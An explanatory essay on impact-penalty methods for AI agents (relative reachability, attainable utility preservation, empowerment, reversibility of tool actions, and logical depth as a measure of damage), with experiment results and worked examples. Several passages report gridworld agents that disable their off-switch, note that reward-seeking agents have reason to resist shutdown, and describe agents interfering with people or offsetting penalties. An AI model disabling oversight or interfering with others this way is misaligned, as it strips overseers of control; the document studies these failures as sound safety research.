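The stepwise baseline has a weakness that these tests don't reveal. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs a penalty for the future breakage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. With the inaction baseline, in which the door stayed shut, the agent does have a reason to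 close the door.

Offsetting is thus sometimes desirable. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should undo the effects of steps it took on the way to its goal, such as opening the door, but not the effects that were the point of the task, such as saving the vase. Neither baseline makes this distinction. The 2020 paper proposes using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no final state to reward, and that an agent that expects more reward has a reason to resist being switched off. They also note that doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues had given the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the baseline is a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

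The 2020 paper formally defines an incentive to interfere. It removes the task reward, so that the agent cares only about the side-effect term. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then does better than the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues apply this to an agent that will later receive a second task, to reach a randomly chosen state. Rewarding the agent simply for being able to reach that state leads to interference. For example, if the world is about to change irreversibly from state A to state B and the agent can prevent the change, then with γ = 0.99 it will do so unless B is at least 100 times as likely as A to be the future task's goal.

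The paper's solution is to give credit only for tasks that would also have been possible by default. If the random state is n steps from the actual state and n′ steps from the baseline, the credit is γ^max(n, n′). In a deterministic world, this equals

γ^n′ − max(γ^n′ − γ^n, 0).

The agent can't influence the first term, and the second is the loss that relative reachability penalises. The two approaches therefore create the same incentives, and the paper proves that they never reward interference in a deterministic world if the baseline is inaction from the start.

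### Goals within reach

Most goals don't require one exact state of the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore proposed protecting the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R_1, R_2 and so on in addition to its task. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward that the agent could collect under R_i if it took action a now and pursued only R_i afterwards. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

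R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve its goals across the whole auxiliary set. The denominator makes the result independent of the units of reward. Relative reachability is a special case of this measure. It uses one auxiliary reward function for each state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and counts only losses.

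The auxiliary functions in these experiments assigned each state a random value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so none of them described a vase or a crate. Turner and colleagues used 30 by default, but five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. They argue that if the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, it would have taken an enormous number of random functions before one happened to protect the crate. They conclude that most goals depend on many of the same options.

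Their five gridworlds tested whether the agent would push the crate into the corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model avoided all five side effects. An agent using relative reachability with the inaction baseline disabled its off-switch and put the vase back.

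When AUP used the inaction baseline instead of the stepwise one, the agent put the vase back. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled the off-switch, which went unpenalized because avoiding shutdown increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether goals are a better basis than states for measuring impact.

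A version that learned without a model also disabled the switch, because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so acting now appears to gain it just one step of reward. But with the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, staying on is worth 250 more than shutting down.

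If a penalty counts gains as well as losses, it applies to an agent that mends a vase or learns to mend vases, as well as to one that breaks them, because each changes what it can achieve later. Krakovna and colleagues warn that such a penalty can hold back desirable change more than one that counts only losses.

Using random reward functions also gives vases very different values from those under relative reachability. Suppose a room has ten vases and each of its 1,024 states has a random reward between 0 and 1. If delays are negligible, the agent can go to the best of the n states within reach and stay there, for an average reward of n/(n + 1). Breaking the first vase reduces n from 1,024 to 512 and lowers this average by about 0.001, while breaking the last reduces n from 2 to 1 and lowers it by 0.17. The first loss is so small because the 512 remaining states nearly always include one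 with a reward close to the previous best. Relative reachability penalizes breaking the first vase most and the last least, so neither method gives ten similar vases similar values.

### From dozens of states to billions

In 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then applied AUP to SafeLife, the test environment based on the Game of Life. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. Learning the values of random functions over so many states would have taken far too much experience, so Turner and his coauthors built a simpler auxiliary reward.

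The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. This autoencoder reduced each view of the grid to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the researchers trained a second network to estimate how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action. The agent then trained on its task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty's weight λ gradually rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

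The tasks were to build patterns of grey cells in marked areas ("append") or to remove red cells ("prune"). The rewards did not depend on the green patterns already on the grid, and the side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed them. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
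|---|---|---|
| Append, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Prune | about 75% | similar |
| Append, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Append, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in the prune task and in the append task with more green cells. Little changed on its own in those tasks, so the agent caused almost every change. But with this penalty the agent earned less reward in every task, and when yellow cells appeared at random, it usually wandered and earned nothing. AUP let the agent push crates, since it could push them back.

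A theorem in the paper explains why. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, then for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the attainable values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, this limit is 9.6, while attainable value can be as high as 100.

It is less clear why one arbitrary number protected the green patterns. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern reduces the attainable value of many reward functions at once, so any one of them is enough to detect the loss. If so, adding more functions should have helped, or at least done no harm, but performance was poor with four or eight. A random function of the raw view, without the autoencoder, had little effect in most tasks. The researchers also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, which would explain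 why reward sometimes rose. The experiment shows that AUP can reduce side effects in a large environment, but it is weaker evidence that AUP does so by preserving options.

### Empowerment

Another way to measure options is empowerment, the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the resulting future state. It measures, in bits, how much the agent can influence what happens. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can bring about. In a room with k intact vases, the agent can break any subset of them, so it can reach 2^k states and has k bits of empowerment. Each broken vase reduces empowerment by one bit, however many are already broken.

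Krakovna and colleagues reject a penalty on lost empowerment because empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not which ones. If one state drops out of reach while another comes within reach, the total stays the same. For example, an agent could take sushi off a conveyor belt and put a vase in its place. The vase would break at the end of the belt, but the agent's empowerment might stay the same, because saving the sushi would offset losing the vase. The agent would then receive no penalty for breaking the vase. Rewarding the agent for high empowerment doesn't work either, because the agent would then interfere with other people to keep its options open.

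Amodei and colleagues had considered the opposite approach, penalizing empowerment, because an agent with more control can cause larger side effects. Turner and colleagues object that the result depends too much on how one encodes the actions. The penalty also has little to do with damage, since an agent that breaks every vase in the room would lower its penalty by losing influence over the vases.

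### The cost of counting options

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. A room with 20 vases has about a million states, and so about 10^12 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues also needed a simulator of the environment to work out what would have happened without the agent. For anything larger than a gridworld, they suggested measuring the reachability of a set of representative states.

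The 2020 paper tests a version of this with a neural network that estimates the value of getting from any state to any other. The network learned from 100 stored states and used ten of them at a time as goals. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. The network still worked, and the agent caused 1.04 side effects per episode instead of 3. In the simple vase environment, the agent caused 0.12 side effects per episode with the network and none with the exact method.

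An AUP agent needs to learn only one value function for each auxiliary reward, however many states there are. In the SafeLife experiments, a training run took 8 GPU-hours with the penalty and 6 without it. The agent didn't need a simulator because it could learn the value of doing nothing from experience, but a penalty for delayed effects generally needs some model of the future. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses no learned values and applies the same penalty to scores from any source, including smaller language models.

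Researchers can now estimate empowerment for language-model agents too. The main difficulty is that text can describe the same state in many ways. A method that counts strings treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different places. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, train networks to give equivalent descriptions similar representations, then estimate how much an action reveals about later states. They tested the method in small text games where they could calculate the true values, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. They aimed to measure how capable agents are, and considered only the influence an agent exerts under its current policy, not the most it could exert.

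Most practical work on reversibility in 2026 addresses only whether an agent can undo one particular action, which takes a single search back to a single state rather than a comparison of all states. *POLAR* (2026) describes a search for a sequence of tool calls that would reverse an agent's action. A step that only compensates for the effect lowers the score, and a step that irreversibly uses something up reduces it to zero. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) argues that a yes-or-no answer is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, and that the agent should ask a human if it cannot guarantee a reversal at an acceptable cost. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that agents can also learn which actions are reversible from the order in which observations usually occur.

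Whether an agent can restore an earlier state depends on how one defines the state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools for AI agents into five classes of reversibility. In one of its tests, an agent creates a table in a database and then deletes it. The user's data is exactly as before, but an empty internal table remains. The agent has restored the earlier state only if the definition of the state leaves out that internal table.

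Their tests also show that the starting-state baseline fails in ordinary software. If a colleague adds a row to the new table before the agent deletes it, the database looks as it did at the start, but the colleague's work is lost. A message to outsiders is worse still, because deleting it doesn't undo their having read it.

### The test changes

Of the seven test changes, the results for those to the novel depend most on what the agent can do. Suppose the agent can type any character. The maximum in R runs over all policies, including one that types out the entire novel, even if the agent hasn't memorized it and has no way to find that policy. So if a delay of a million keystrokes lowers reachability only slightly, the novel remains within reach after the agent overwrites the only copy, and relative reachability is close to zero. It is also close to zero when the agent erases the encryption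 key, because some policy types the correct 256 bits. The same reasoning gives the right answer for the deck of cards, which the agent can put in any order.

The 2018 experiments avoided this problem by counting a state as reachable only after the agent had seen the steps that lead to it. Another solution is to restrict what the agent can do. Suppose it can copy and delete files, encrypt and decrypt them with stored keys, and fill them with zeros or new random bits, but cannot type text. Once the last copy of the novel is gone, no command brings it back. γ must still be less than 1, because an agent that keeps filling the disk with random bits will eventually reproduce the novel. With γ = 1 the delay would not matter, so the text would never count as lost.

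The table shows which changes each measure penalises, assuming that γ is slightly below 1, that the record of the vase includes only whether it is whole, and that the second novel would otherwise have been lost.

| Test change | Relative reachability, agent can type any text | Relative reachability, file commands only | Loss of empowerment, file commands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vase shattered | penalty | penalty | penalty |
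| 2. Deck reshuffled | almost none | almost none | none |
| 3. Air stirred, recorded as temperature and pressure | none | none | none |
| 3. Air stirred, recorded molecule by molecule | penalty | penalty | none |
| 4. Text to random bits | almost none | penalty | none |
| 5. Text to zeros | almost none | penalty | penalty |
| 6. Text encrypted, key kept | almost none | almost none | none |
| 6. Text encrypted, key erased | almost none | penalty | none |
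| 7. Text replaced | almost none | penalty | none |

As with the second novel, empowerment does not register the loss when the agent overwrites the text with noise. The agent can no longer keep the novel, but it can now keep that particular string of noise, which was practically out of reach before, so the number of files it can keep is unchanged. Overwriting the text with zeros does lower empowerment, because the agent could already produce zeros whenever it liked and gains no new option in return for the novel.

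Whether stirring the air in a room counts as damage depends on how the state is described. If the state records only temperature and pressure, stirring changes nothing. If it records every molecule, a single step across the room makes nearly every previously reachable arrangement unreachable and about as many new ones reachable. Relative reachability doesn't count the new ones, so it assigns almost the same large penalty to any movement, and chaotic permissiveness returns. Empowerment stays the same because the number of options does, which gives the right result for the air but the wrong one for the second novel.

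Relative reachability with file commands gives sensible answers for all the changes to the text. But suppose the disk had contained 8 million random bits that nobody had ever recorded or wanted. Overwriting them would incur the same penalty as overwriting the novel. Each state that contains the novel corresponds to one that contains the noise in its place, and the file commands work identically on both, so the two acts close off equally many states. K(before|after) does even worse, because it makes the loss of the noise four times as large as the loss of the novel.

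Random auxiliary rewards don't help, because they are chosen without regard to what a file contains. Adding a reward for having novels to read does help, much like Krakovna and colleagues' suggestion to give more weight to states that people value. A designer could also declare that all files of noise are the same state, so that the agent is penalized for overwriting the novel but not for overwriting one noise file with another. But counting options doesn't give the designer a way to tell noise from a novel, because that requires a measure that depends on the file's content.

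## Logical depth: structure that took long computation to make

Logical depth is the time that the shortest program for an object takes to produce it. The shortest program for a file of noise contains the noise and only has to print it, but the shortest program for a novel might have to calculate for a very long time. Andrey Kolmogorov remarked in the 1960s that some objects have very short programs that need a "thoroughly unreal duration" to run (Bédard, *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, 2020), but he published nothing more on the subject. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, turned the idea into a measure of organisation in the late 1980s.

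In *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, Bennett (2018) explains that his reasoning starts from Occam's razor. Every program that outputs an object is a hypothesis about how the object came about. The shortest program is the most plausible hypothesis because it assumes the least. Its running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. An object is deep if every plausible hypothesis involves a long computation.

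### The definition

The running time of the shortest program alone would be an unstable measure of depth. Suppose the shortest program for x has 1,000 bits and runs for 10^12 steps, while another has 1,001 bits and runs for only 10^6. The second program is only one bit longer, so we couldn't rule out that it produced x, yet using the first would make x seem a million times deeper.

Bennett therefore takes all programs into account. Imagine a universal computer that receives its program from the tosses of a fair coin. Its chance of receiving one particular program of k bits is 2^(−k). Let P(x) be the chance that it outputs x and halts, and P_t(x) the chance that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

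P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b).

In other words, if the random computer has produced x, the chance that it took no more than t steps is less than the chance of tossing b tails in a row. In the example, the 1,001-bit program accounts for a third of P(x), assuming that no other program contributes much. With two bits of confidence, x is therefore only about 10^6 steps deep. If the faster program had 1,050 bits, it would account for less than one part in 2^50 of P(x), and x would be about 10^12 steps deep with 50 bits of confidence.

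The confidence parameter b is unavoidable, though Bennett concedes that it may seem a nuisance. Many different computations can produce any given string, including one that prints it by luck, so the string alone never proves how it arose. It can only make a quick origin improbable, as data in a statistical test can make a hypothesis improbable. Depth can also be very sensitive to the choice of b. The 2013 paper *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* proves that for some strings, adding one bit to b lowers the depth by an incomputably large amount.

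A second version of the definition is easier to use in proofs. It defines D_b(x) as the running time of the fastest program for x that cannot be compressed by b bits or more. Every faster program for x therefore contains at least b bits of what Bennett calls ad hoc assumptions. The two versions give similar results, so D_b(x) can stand for the depth of x under either.

### Why zeros and coin tosses are both shallow

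A short loop prints 8 million zeros in roughly 8 million steps, and it accounts for much of the probability that a random program outputs them. For 8 million coin tosses, P(x) is minuscule, but most of that probability comes from programs that contain the tosses and print them, which also takes about 8 million steps. Mixing order with noise by alternating zeros and random bits also gives a shallow string, because a program can quickly construct it from the random bits.

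A quick program for an object limits how confidently anyone can call that object deep. If a program of k bits outputs x within t steps, P_t(x) is at least 2^(−k), while P(x) is about 2^(−K(x)). The ratio P_t(x)/P(x) is then at least about 2^(−(k − K(x))), so x cannot be t-deep with much more than k − K(x) bits of confidence. For the coin tosses, k and K(x) are both close to 8 million, and the difference is almost nothing. For the zeros, k is only a few hundred bits, so the difference is at most that.

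An object is thus deep only if its shortest program is much shorter than its shortest quick program. This condition is hard for the novel in the test changes to meet. A decompressor restores the novel in about a second from a compressed form of about 2 million bits. If its Kolmogorov complexity were exactly 2 million bits, the novel would be shallow. It could be deep only if a slower, even shorter program also produced it.

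### Fossils, rocks and the digits of pi

A fossil is Bennett's standard example of a deep object, because it is plausible only as a by-product of a long evolution. Even a microscopic fossil can be evidence of an arbitrarily long process, so a fragment may be nearly as deep as the whole system it came from. The matching surfaces of broken glass have a lot of mutual information but are shallow by comparison, because a single blow explains them.

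An old rock shows the difference between depth and age. The ratio of isotopes in it may show that it solidified a billion years ago, but a program can calculate that ratio from the formula for exponential decay without simulating a billion years. The rock's history was long but, in Bennett's words, "rather uneventful". Bennett makes a similar point about the sun in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). The sun's proportions of hydrogen and helium are evidence of its age, but its turbulence soon wipes out details such as the positions of past sunspots.

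The second million digits of pi look random, but a short program can produce them by calculating pi, discarding the first million digits and printing the next million. No known program is both shorter than the digits and much quicker than this, so they could be deep, though nobody has proved it. Even if they are, their depth would be modest by today's standards, because an ordinary computer can calculate two million digits of pi in about a second.

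Bennett constructs a string that is provably deep. For a number N of at least a few thousand, it is the first N-bit string that computations running for fewer than 2^N steps produce with a total probability below 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist, because there are 2^N strings of that length and at most 2^(N/2) of them can have a probability of 2^(−N/2) or more. But a short program can find the string by simulating all of those computations. The program needs only about log N bits to specify N and a constant c bits for the instructions, so P(x) is comparatively large. The string is therefore 2^N-deep with about N/2 − log N − c bits of confidence. Running the program would take a doubly exponential number of steps, so no physical process could do it.

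### The slow growth law

Bennett's main theorem about depth is the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett applies the law to his bottle of sterile nutrient broth. The second law of thermodynamics allows the broth to turn into bacteria, but the slow growth law makes a quick change extremely unlikely. Adding one bacterium removes this obstacle, because that cell is already almost as deep as the bottleful of descendants it will soon produce.

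The proof uses the second version of the definition and two levels of confidence, a lower one b₁ and a higher one b₂.

1. Let p be the program that sets the depth of the starting object x. It outputs x in D_b₁(x) steps, and no one could compress it by b₁ bits or more.
2. Toss a coin to choose a program q, and suppose that q turns x into y in T steps. Running p and then q is one way to make y, and it takes about D_b₁(x) + T steps.
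3. For y to be deeper than this at the higher level b₂, the combined program must not count. So there must be a description of p and q together that is at least b₂ bits shorter than the two programs.
4. Fewer than b₁ of the saved bits can come from p alone. The remaining b₂ − b₁ or so must come from q, either because q has regularities of its own or because it repeats something in p.
5. But q is random, and the chance of being able to save k bits on a random program is at most about 2^(−k), even with p as a guide. The chance that y is so deep is therefore at most about 2^(−(b₂ − b₁)).

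With a difference of 50 bits, this is about one in 10^15, multiplied by a constant. The result for deterministic processes follows because a process that a 2,000-bit program can describe has a chance of 2^(−2,000) of coming up in the coin tosses. If b₂ − b₁ exceeds 2,000 by a large enough constant, the total chance of making something too deep is smaller than that, so this process cannot make something too deep. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, a 2024 paper, gives a more direct proof of the law for infinite sequences.

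Depth is independent of the machine, and the slow growth law holds, only up to a polynomial in the running time. Bennett gives the example of one machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to simulate t steps of another, so a computation of a million steps on one may take a trillion on the other. The confidence parameter can also shift by a constant plus a term of order log b. Bennett puts the constant at typically a few thousand bits for simple machines, so the depth of anything shorter than that means little.

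*Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* (2026) points out that a state has two very different depths if a quantum computer can prepare it in far fewer steps than a classical computer can. Most theorists expect such states to exist.

### A property of the object, not of its history

Logical depth depends only on the object as it is now. It is the time the quickest plausible route to that object would take, even if the actual route took much longer. Thermodynamic depth, a measure by Lloyd and Pagels, depends on the object's actual history. Shalizi's *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes it as the amount of information needed to specify the trajectory that led to the final state. Bennett says an igneous rock would have a large thermodynamic depth, because its formation dissipated a great deal of energy, but a small logical depth.

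Thermodynamic depth is a poor basis for a damage penalty because it grows with everything that has happened, so it would tend to rise when an agent destroys something. If an agent erases a novel, the years of writing remain part of the disk's history, and the erasure adds another event. An agent could also raise the measure by dissipating energy to no purpose.

Logical depth can fall over time. Bennett describes a row of cells that starts in a nearly regular pattern and changes according to a fixed rule. At first the row gets deeper, because the simplest way to explain its state is to run the rule from the beginning. But a program that does this must also specify when to stop, and after an immensely long time the number of steps can be so large that writing it down takes about n bits for a row of n cells. The row is then shallow, because its true history is no simpler an explanation than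 a program that prints it cell by cell.

Something similar happens when living things decay. Bennett said that the bacteria are probably still quite deep just after they die, but become shallow once they have decayed into an equilibrium mixture of carbon dioxide, water and so on. A deep object can therefore quickly lose depth that took billions of years to develop.

### Penalising a fall in depth

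These properties suggest a deviation measure that counts only losses of depth:

d(s; s′) = max(log D_b(s′) − log D_b(s), 0).

As before, s is the actual state and s′ the baseline. The logarithm limits the effect of changing computers, since squaring a running time only doubles its logarithm.

In the closest precedent, *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye argue that any agent, whether a person, a robot or an extraterrestrial, should preserve organised complexity, increase it and promote systems that increase it further. They use logical depth to define organised complexity because they hold that an object has more value the harder it would be to rebuild. They also chose it partly because its definition is purely mathematical and doesn't refer to humans. A forum post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, goes further and makes a form of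 depth the agent's whole goal.

The slow growth law makes the idea of rebuilding precise. If an action reduces the depth of the world from 10^20 steps to 10^7, no fast process is likely to make anything as deep from what remains. Recovery takes about 10^20 steps of computation, up to the usual slack. This avoids the problem that relative reachability has with an agent that can type any text. The agent would have to find the right keystrokes by chance, which is improbable under the law.

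A penalty based on depth also handles backups sensibly. Bennett notes that copying an object, or padding it with zeros or random digits, hardly changes its depth. An agent can therefore delete a spare copy without a penalty, but not the last one. The penalty handles partial damage less well. If the agent deletes half of the novel, the other half probably contains evidence of an equally long history, so the depth barely falls.

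What does fall is the confidence. Bennett observes that sending a deep object through a noisy channel lowers its significance while leaving its depth much the same. A designer could exploit this by fixing t and penalising a fall in

log₂(P(x) / P_t(x)),

which is the greatest confidence with which x is t-deep. If each half of the novel contributes its own evidence, deleting one of them then costs the agent about half the bits. Deleting a spare copy still costs almost nothing.

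### The test changes

The scores below use a confidence of 100,000 bits, which is far more than any statistical purpose requires but makes the constants of a few thousand bits unimportant. For the novel to be deep at this level, a slow program must be at least 100,000 bits, or 5%, shorter than the shortest quick program, which is about 2 million bits. Each score covers only the record of the object that the agent alters.

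| Test change | Depth before | Depth after | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vase shattered | low | low | none | provable if the cracks are random |
| 2. Deck reshuffled | low | low | none | provable |
| 3. Air stirred | low | low | none | provable if the molecules are randomly arranged |
| 4. Text to random bits | high | low | full | plausible |
| 5. Text to zeros | high | low | full | plausible |
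| 6. Text encrypted, key kept | high | high | almost none | provable |
| 6. Text encrypted, key erased | high | high | almost none | provable |
| 7. Text replaced | high | high | none | plausible |

Under logical depth, both overwritings count as equal damage, because depth falls to the same low level in both cases. Neither the change in Kolmogorov complexity nor information distance treated them alike. Logical depth also passes the test that relative reachability failed, because overwriting a file of unwanted noise incurs no penalty when the noise was shallow to begin with.

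Stirring the air incurs no penalty either, even if the record includes every molecule. Bennett explains that the state of a system at equilibrium no longer depends on its history, and a program can describe it adequately by drawing a random arrangement from a simple distribution. Stirring replaces one such arrangement with another. A penalty on lost depth would therefore avoid chaotic permissiveness without requiring anyone to choose temperature and pressure as the variables that matter.

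Logical depth fails to count breaking a vase as damage. A plain round vase is shallow because a short program can quickly generate its shape by rotating a simple profile. Shattering it adds random cracks, which are also shallow. Bennett thinks that even a beer-can pull-tab is evidence of the civilisation that made it, which could make a vase deeper than its shape suggests. But the shards are evidence of that civilisation too, so the depth still wouldn't fall.

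Encryption exposes a different weakness, because an encrypted novel stays almost as deep as the original even when nobody can read it. Recovering the text takes a 256-bit key and a decryption program of perhaps a few thousand bits. Since decryption is fast, the encrypted file must be almost as deep as the novel, by the slow growth law. This holds whether or not anyone still has the key, because P(x) and P_t(x) include programs that contain the right key by chance. Bennett calls an object cryptic if it is hard to work out a near-minimal program for it from the object itself, and the encrypted novel is a good candidate.

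Replacing the novel with an equally deep one doesn't change the depth, so the measure doesn't reflect the loss. The slow growth law concerns the difficulty of making something as deep as the original, not of remaking the original itself.

### Which scores can be proved

Bennett says that one can prove an object is deep, with exponential effort, but not that it is shallow. A string that looks random may be the output of a short program that runs for a very long time before halting, and there is no general way to rule this out.

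At a high enough confidence, however, that limit does not apply to some objects. If a quick program shorter than 100,000 bits produces an object, the object cannot be deep with 100,000 bits of confidence, whatever slower programs exist. This covers the zeros, the order of the cards and the intact vase. For noise, the proof is about the process that generates it rather than the individual file. To be deep at this level, a file of 8 million coin tosses would need a program about 100,000 bits shorter than itself, and the chance of that is roughly 2^(−100,000).

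The novel's depth is the doubtful entry, and both full penalties depend on it. Vidal and Delahaye write that a novel has high depth because it results from extensive elaboration, but that isn't a proof. A proof would need a slow program for the novel that is at least 100,000 bits shorter than any quick one, and nobody has such a program. It would also have to show that no collection of quick programs does nearly as well. The direct way to show this is to run every program of up to about 2 million bits for t steps, and there are around 2^2,000,000 of them.

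The slow program plausibly exists, because the words of a novel depend on what people want and fear, where they live and how their language developed. A program that simulated enough of this might predict the text better than any quick statistical model could. But it would also need bits to specify the accidents of history that led to this novel instead of another. The novel is deep only if the simulation saves more bits on the text than it uses to specify those accidents, and no one has calculated either number.

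Bennett explains that to show a process is unlikely to make anything deeper than t, it is usually enough to simulate it in about t steps and apply the slow growth law. Showing that a process does make deep things is harder, because one must rule out every equally simple process that could have made them faster. Bennett notes that even the existence of physical systems whose depth grows exponentially with their size depends on unproved conjectures in complexity theory, such as the existence of cryptographically strong random-number generators.

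### Is running time a measure of structure?

A short program can also run quickly and still produce something intricate. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, give Conway's Game of Life as an example. Running it for 1,000 generations on a grid of a million cells takes only a billion cell updates, which a computer can finish in seconds, but the result can be full of elaborate patterns. They wanted a measure that would be high when cream has formed tendrils in a cup of coffee, and low before and after the cream mixes. Depth is a doubtful choice because generating the tendrils need not take long.

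Bennett would accept that such patterns are shallow. He rejects self-similarity as a measure of complexity partly because cellular automata can produce self-similar patterns quickly. Excluding what a simple process can make quickly is reasonable in a theory of how life and other organised systems arise, but it works in a definition of damage only if whatever is quick to compute is also easy to replace.

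A shallow structure is often hard to restore, because finding the short program that produces it can take far longer than running that program. If the agent erases the only copy of a Game of Life pattern, along with any record of its starting position, a person who remembers how the pattern looked may search for years without finding a start that leads to it. The pattern is still shallow, because depth counts only the time needed to run the program. A sand mandala may take monks days to lay out, but a drawing program can reproduce its geometric design almost at once, so a penalty based on depth would not count sweeping it away as damage.

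Running time can also be high for objects with little structure that anyone cares about. Vidal and Delahaye cite the Bitcoin blockchain as very logically deep, but most of the computation behind it consists of trying numbers until a hash function returns a small enough result. Bennett's provably deep string is a clearer example, because it has no readable content yet is deeper than anything a physical process could make.

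## Objections to penalising lost depth

Penalising an agent for lost depth requires choosing what to measure the depth of. Measuring the whole world seems safest, since the agent's actions could affect any part of it, but the depth of a collection is not the sum of its objects' depths. A million objects with a common history, like Bennett's bacteria, may together be barely deeper than one of them.

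### Burning a library in a literate world

Bennett once found the pull-tab of a beer can on the ground outside his hotel. He called it a worthless by-product of evolution, but so improbable without a civilisation to make it that it probably made the ground nearly as deep as that civilisation. A colleague asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the palace in Granada, and Bennett answered that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". Both are evidence of biological and cultural evolution in general, and the palace adds only evidence of history that a civilisation could have skipped and still made beer cans. Bennett suggested that little depth ever disappears, because deep objects make their surroundings deep in this way.

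Suppose the quickest plausible history of the world without a certain library takes 10^30 steps, and the library's books are evidence of another 10^20 steps. On a serial computer, which does one step at a time, burning the library lowers the world's depth from 10^30 + 10^20 steps to 10^30. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty log D(s′) − log D(s) is 1.4 × 10^(−10). Burning a million such libraries raises it to 1.4 × 10^(−4). The choice of machine can change depth polynomially, so differences this small are not meaningful.

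The penalty can even vanish if depth is measured on a parallel computer that simulates all the processes of a civilisation at once. As Bennett explains, such a computer can produce any plausible by-product of the civilisation without taking longer. The library then adds depth only if its books are evidence of a longer history than everything else in the world. Killing people would barely raise the penalty either, because their bodies and buildings would still be evidence of nearly the same history.

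Penalising lost confidence works better here than penalising lost depth. For a fixed time t, each book increases the confidence, log₂(P/P_t), by the number of bits that slow programs save in describing it compared with programs limited to t steps. If 10,000 unique books each contribute 100,000 bits, burning them reduces the total by a billion bits. But the agent can offset this loss by running an unrelated computation for more than t steps and storing a billion bits of output that no quick program could reproduce. The slow growth law rules this out only if t exceeds all the computing the agent can do, and nobody knows how many bits a book would still contribute at such a large t.

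### Scoring objects one at a time

A designer could instead measure each object separately and add up the losses. The loss of the library then counts in full, because the books are deep and the ashes are shallow. But every spare copy also counts in full, so pulping one paperback from a print run of 100,000 carries the same penalty as burning the only manuscript. Every bacterium counts in full too, so boiling a pan of water that contains a million of them could carry a larger penalty than burning 10,000 unique books.

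Scoring objects separately also misses structure that exists only between them. Bennett's example uses XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Let x be a deep string, r a string of coin tosses of the same length, and y the XOR of the two. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, then y is 1101, and the XOR of r and y gives x again. The string y is as random as r, because the coin tosses determine which bits of x are flipped. Both r and y are therefore almost certainly shallow, but the pair is deep, because a quick program can recover x from it.

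Suppose a novel is encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the file. The key is on one disk, the encrypted novel is on another, and no other copy exists. If the agent erases either disk, the novel is lost, but separate depth scores for the two disks show no loss.

Scoring disks in pairs would solve this case, but someone could split the novel across ten disks. Nine would hold random strings, and the tenth would hold the XOR of all nine with the novel. Any nine of the ten disks are then jointly random, so a loss would show up only in a score that covers all ten. To guard against every such split, the agent would have to score the whole world at once, and the loss of a library would again count for almost nothing.

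### Depth relative to what is left

*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* also defines relative depth. A string y is deep relative to x if all near-minimal programs for computing y from x run slowly. The key and the encrypted novel are each shallow alone, but deep relative to each other. *Relativized depth* (2021) extends the idea to infinite sequences, using programs that can look up any part of a sequence A. A sequence X is deep relative to A if, for every computable time limit, the number of extra bits these programs need to meet it grows without bound as they reproduce longer stretches of X.

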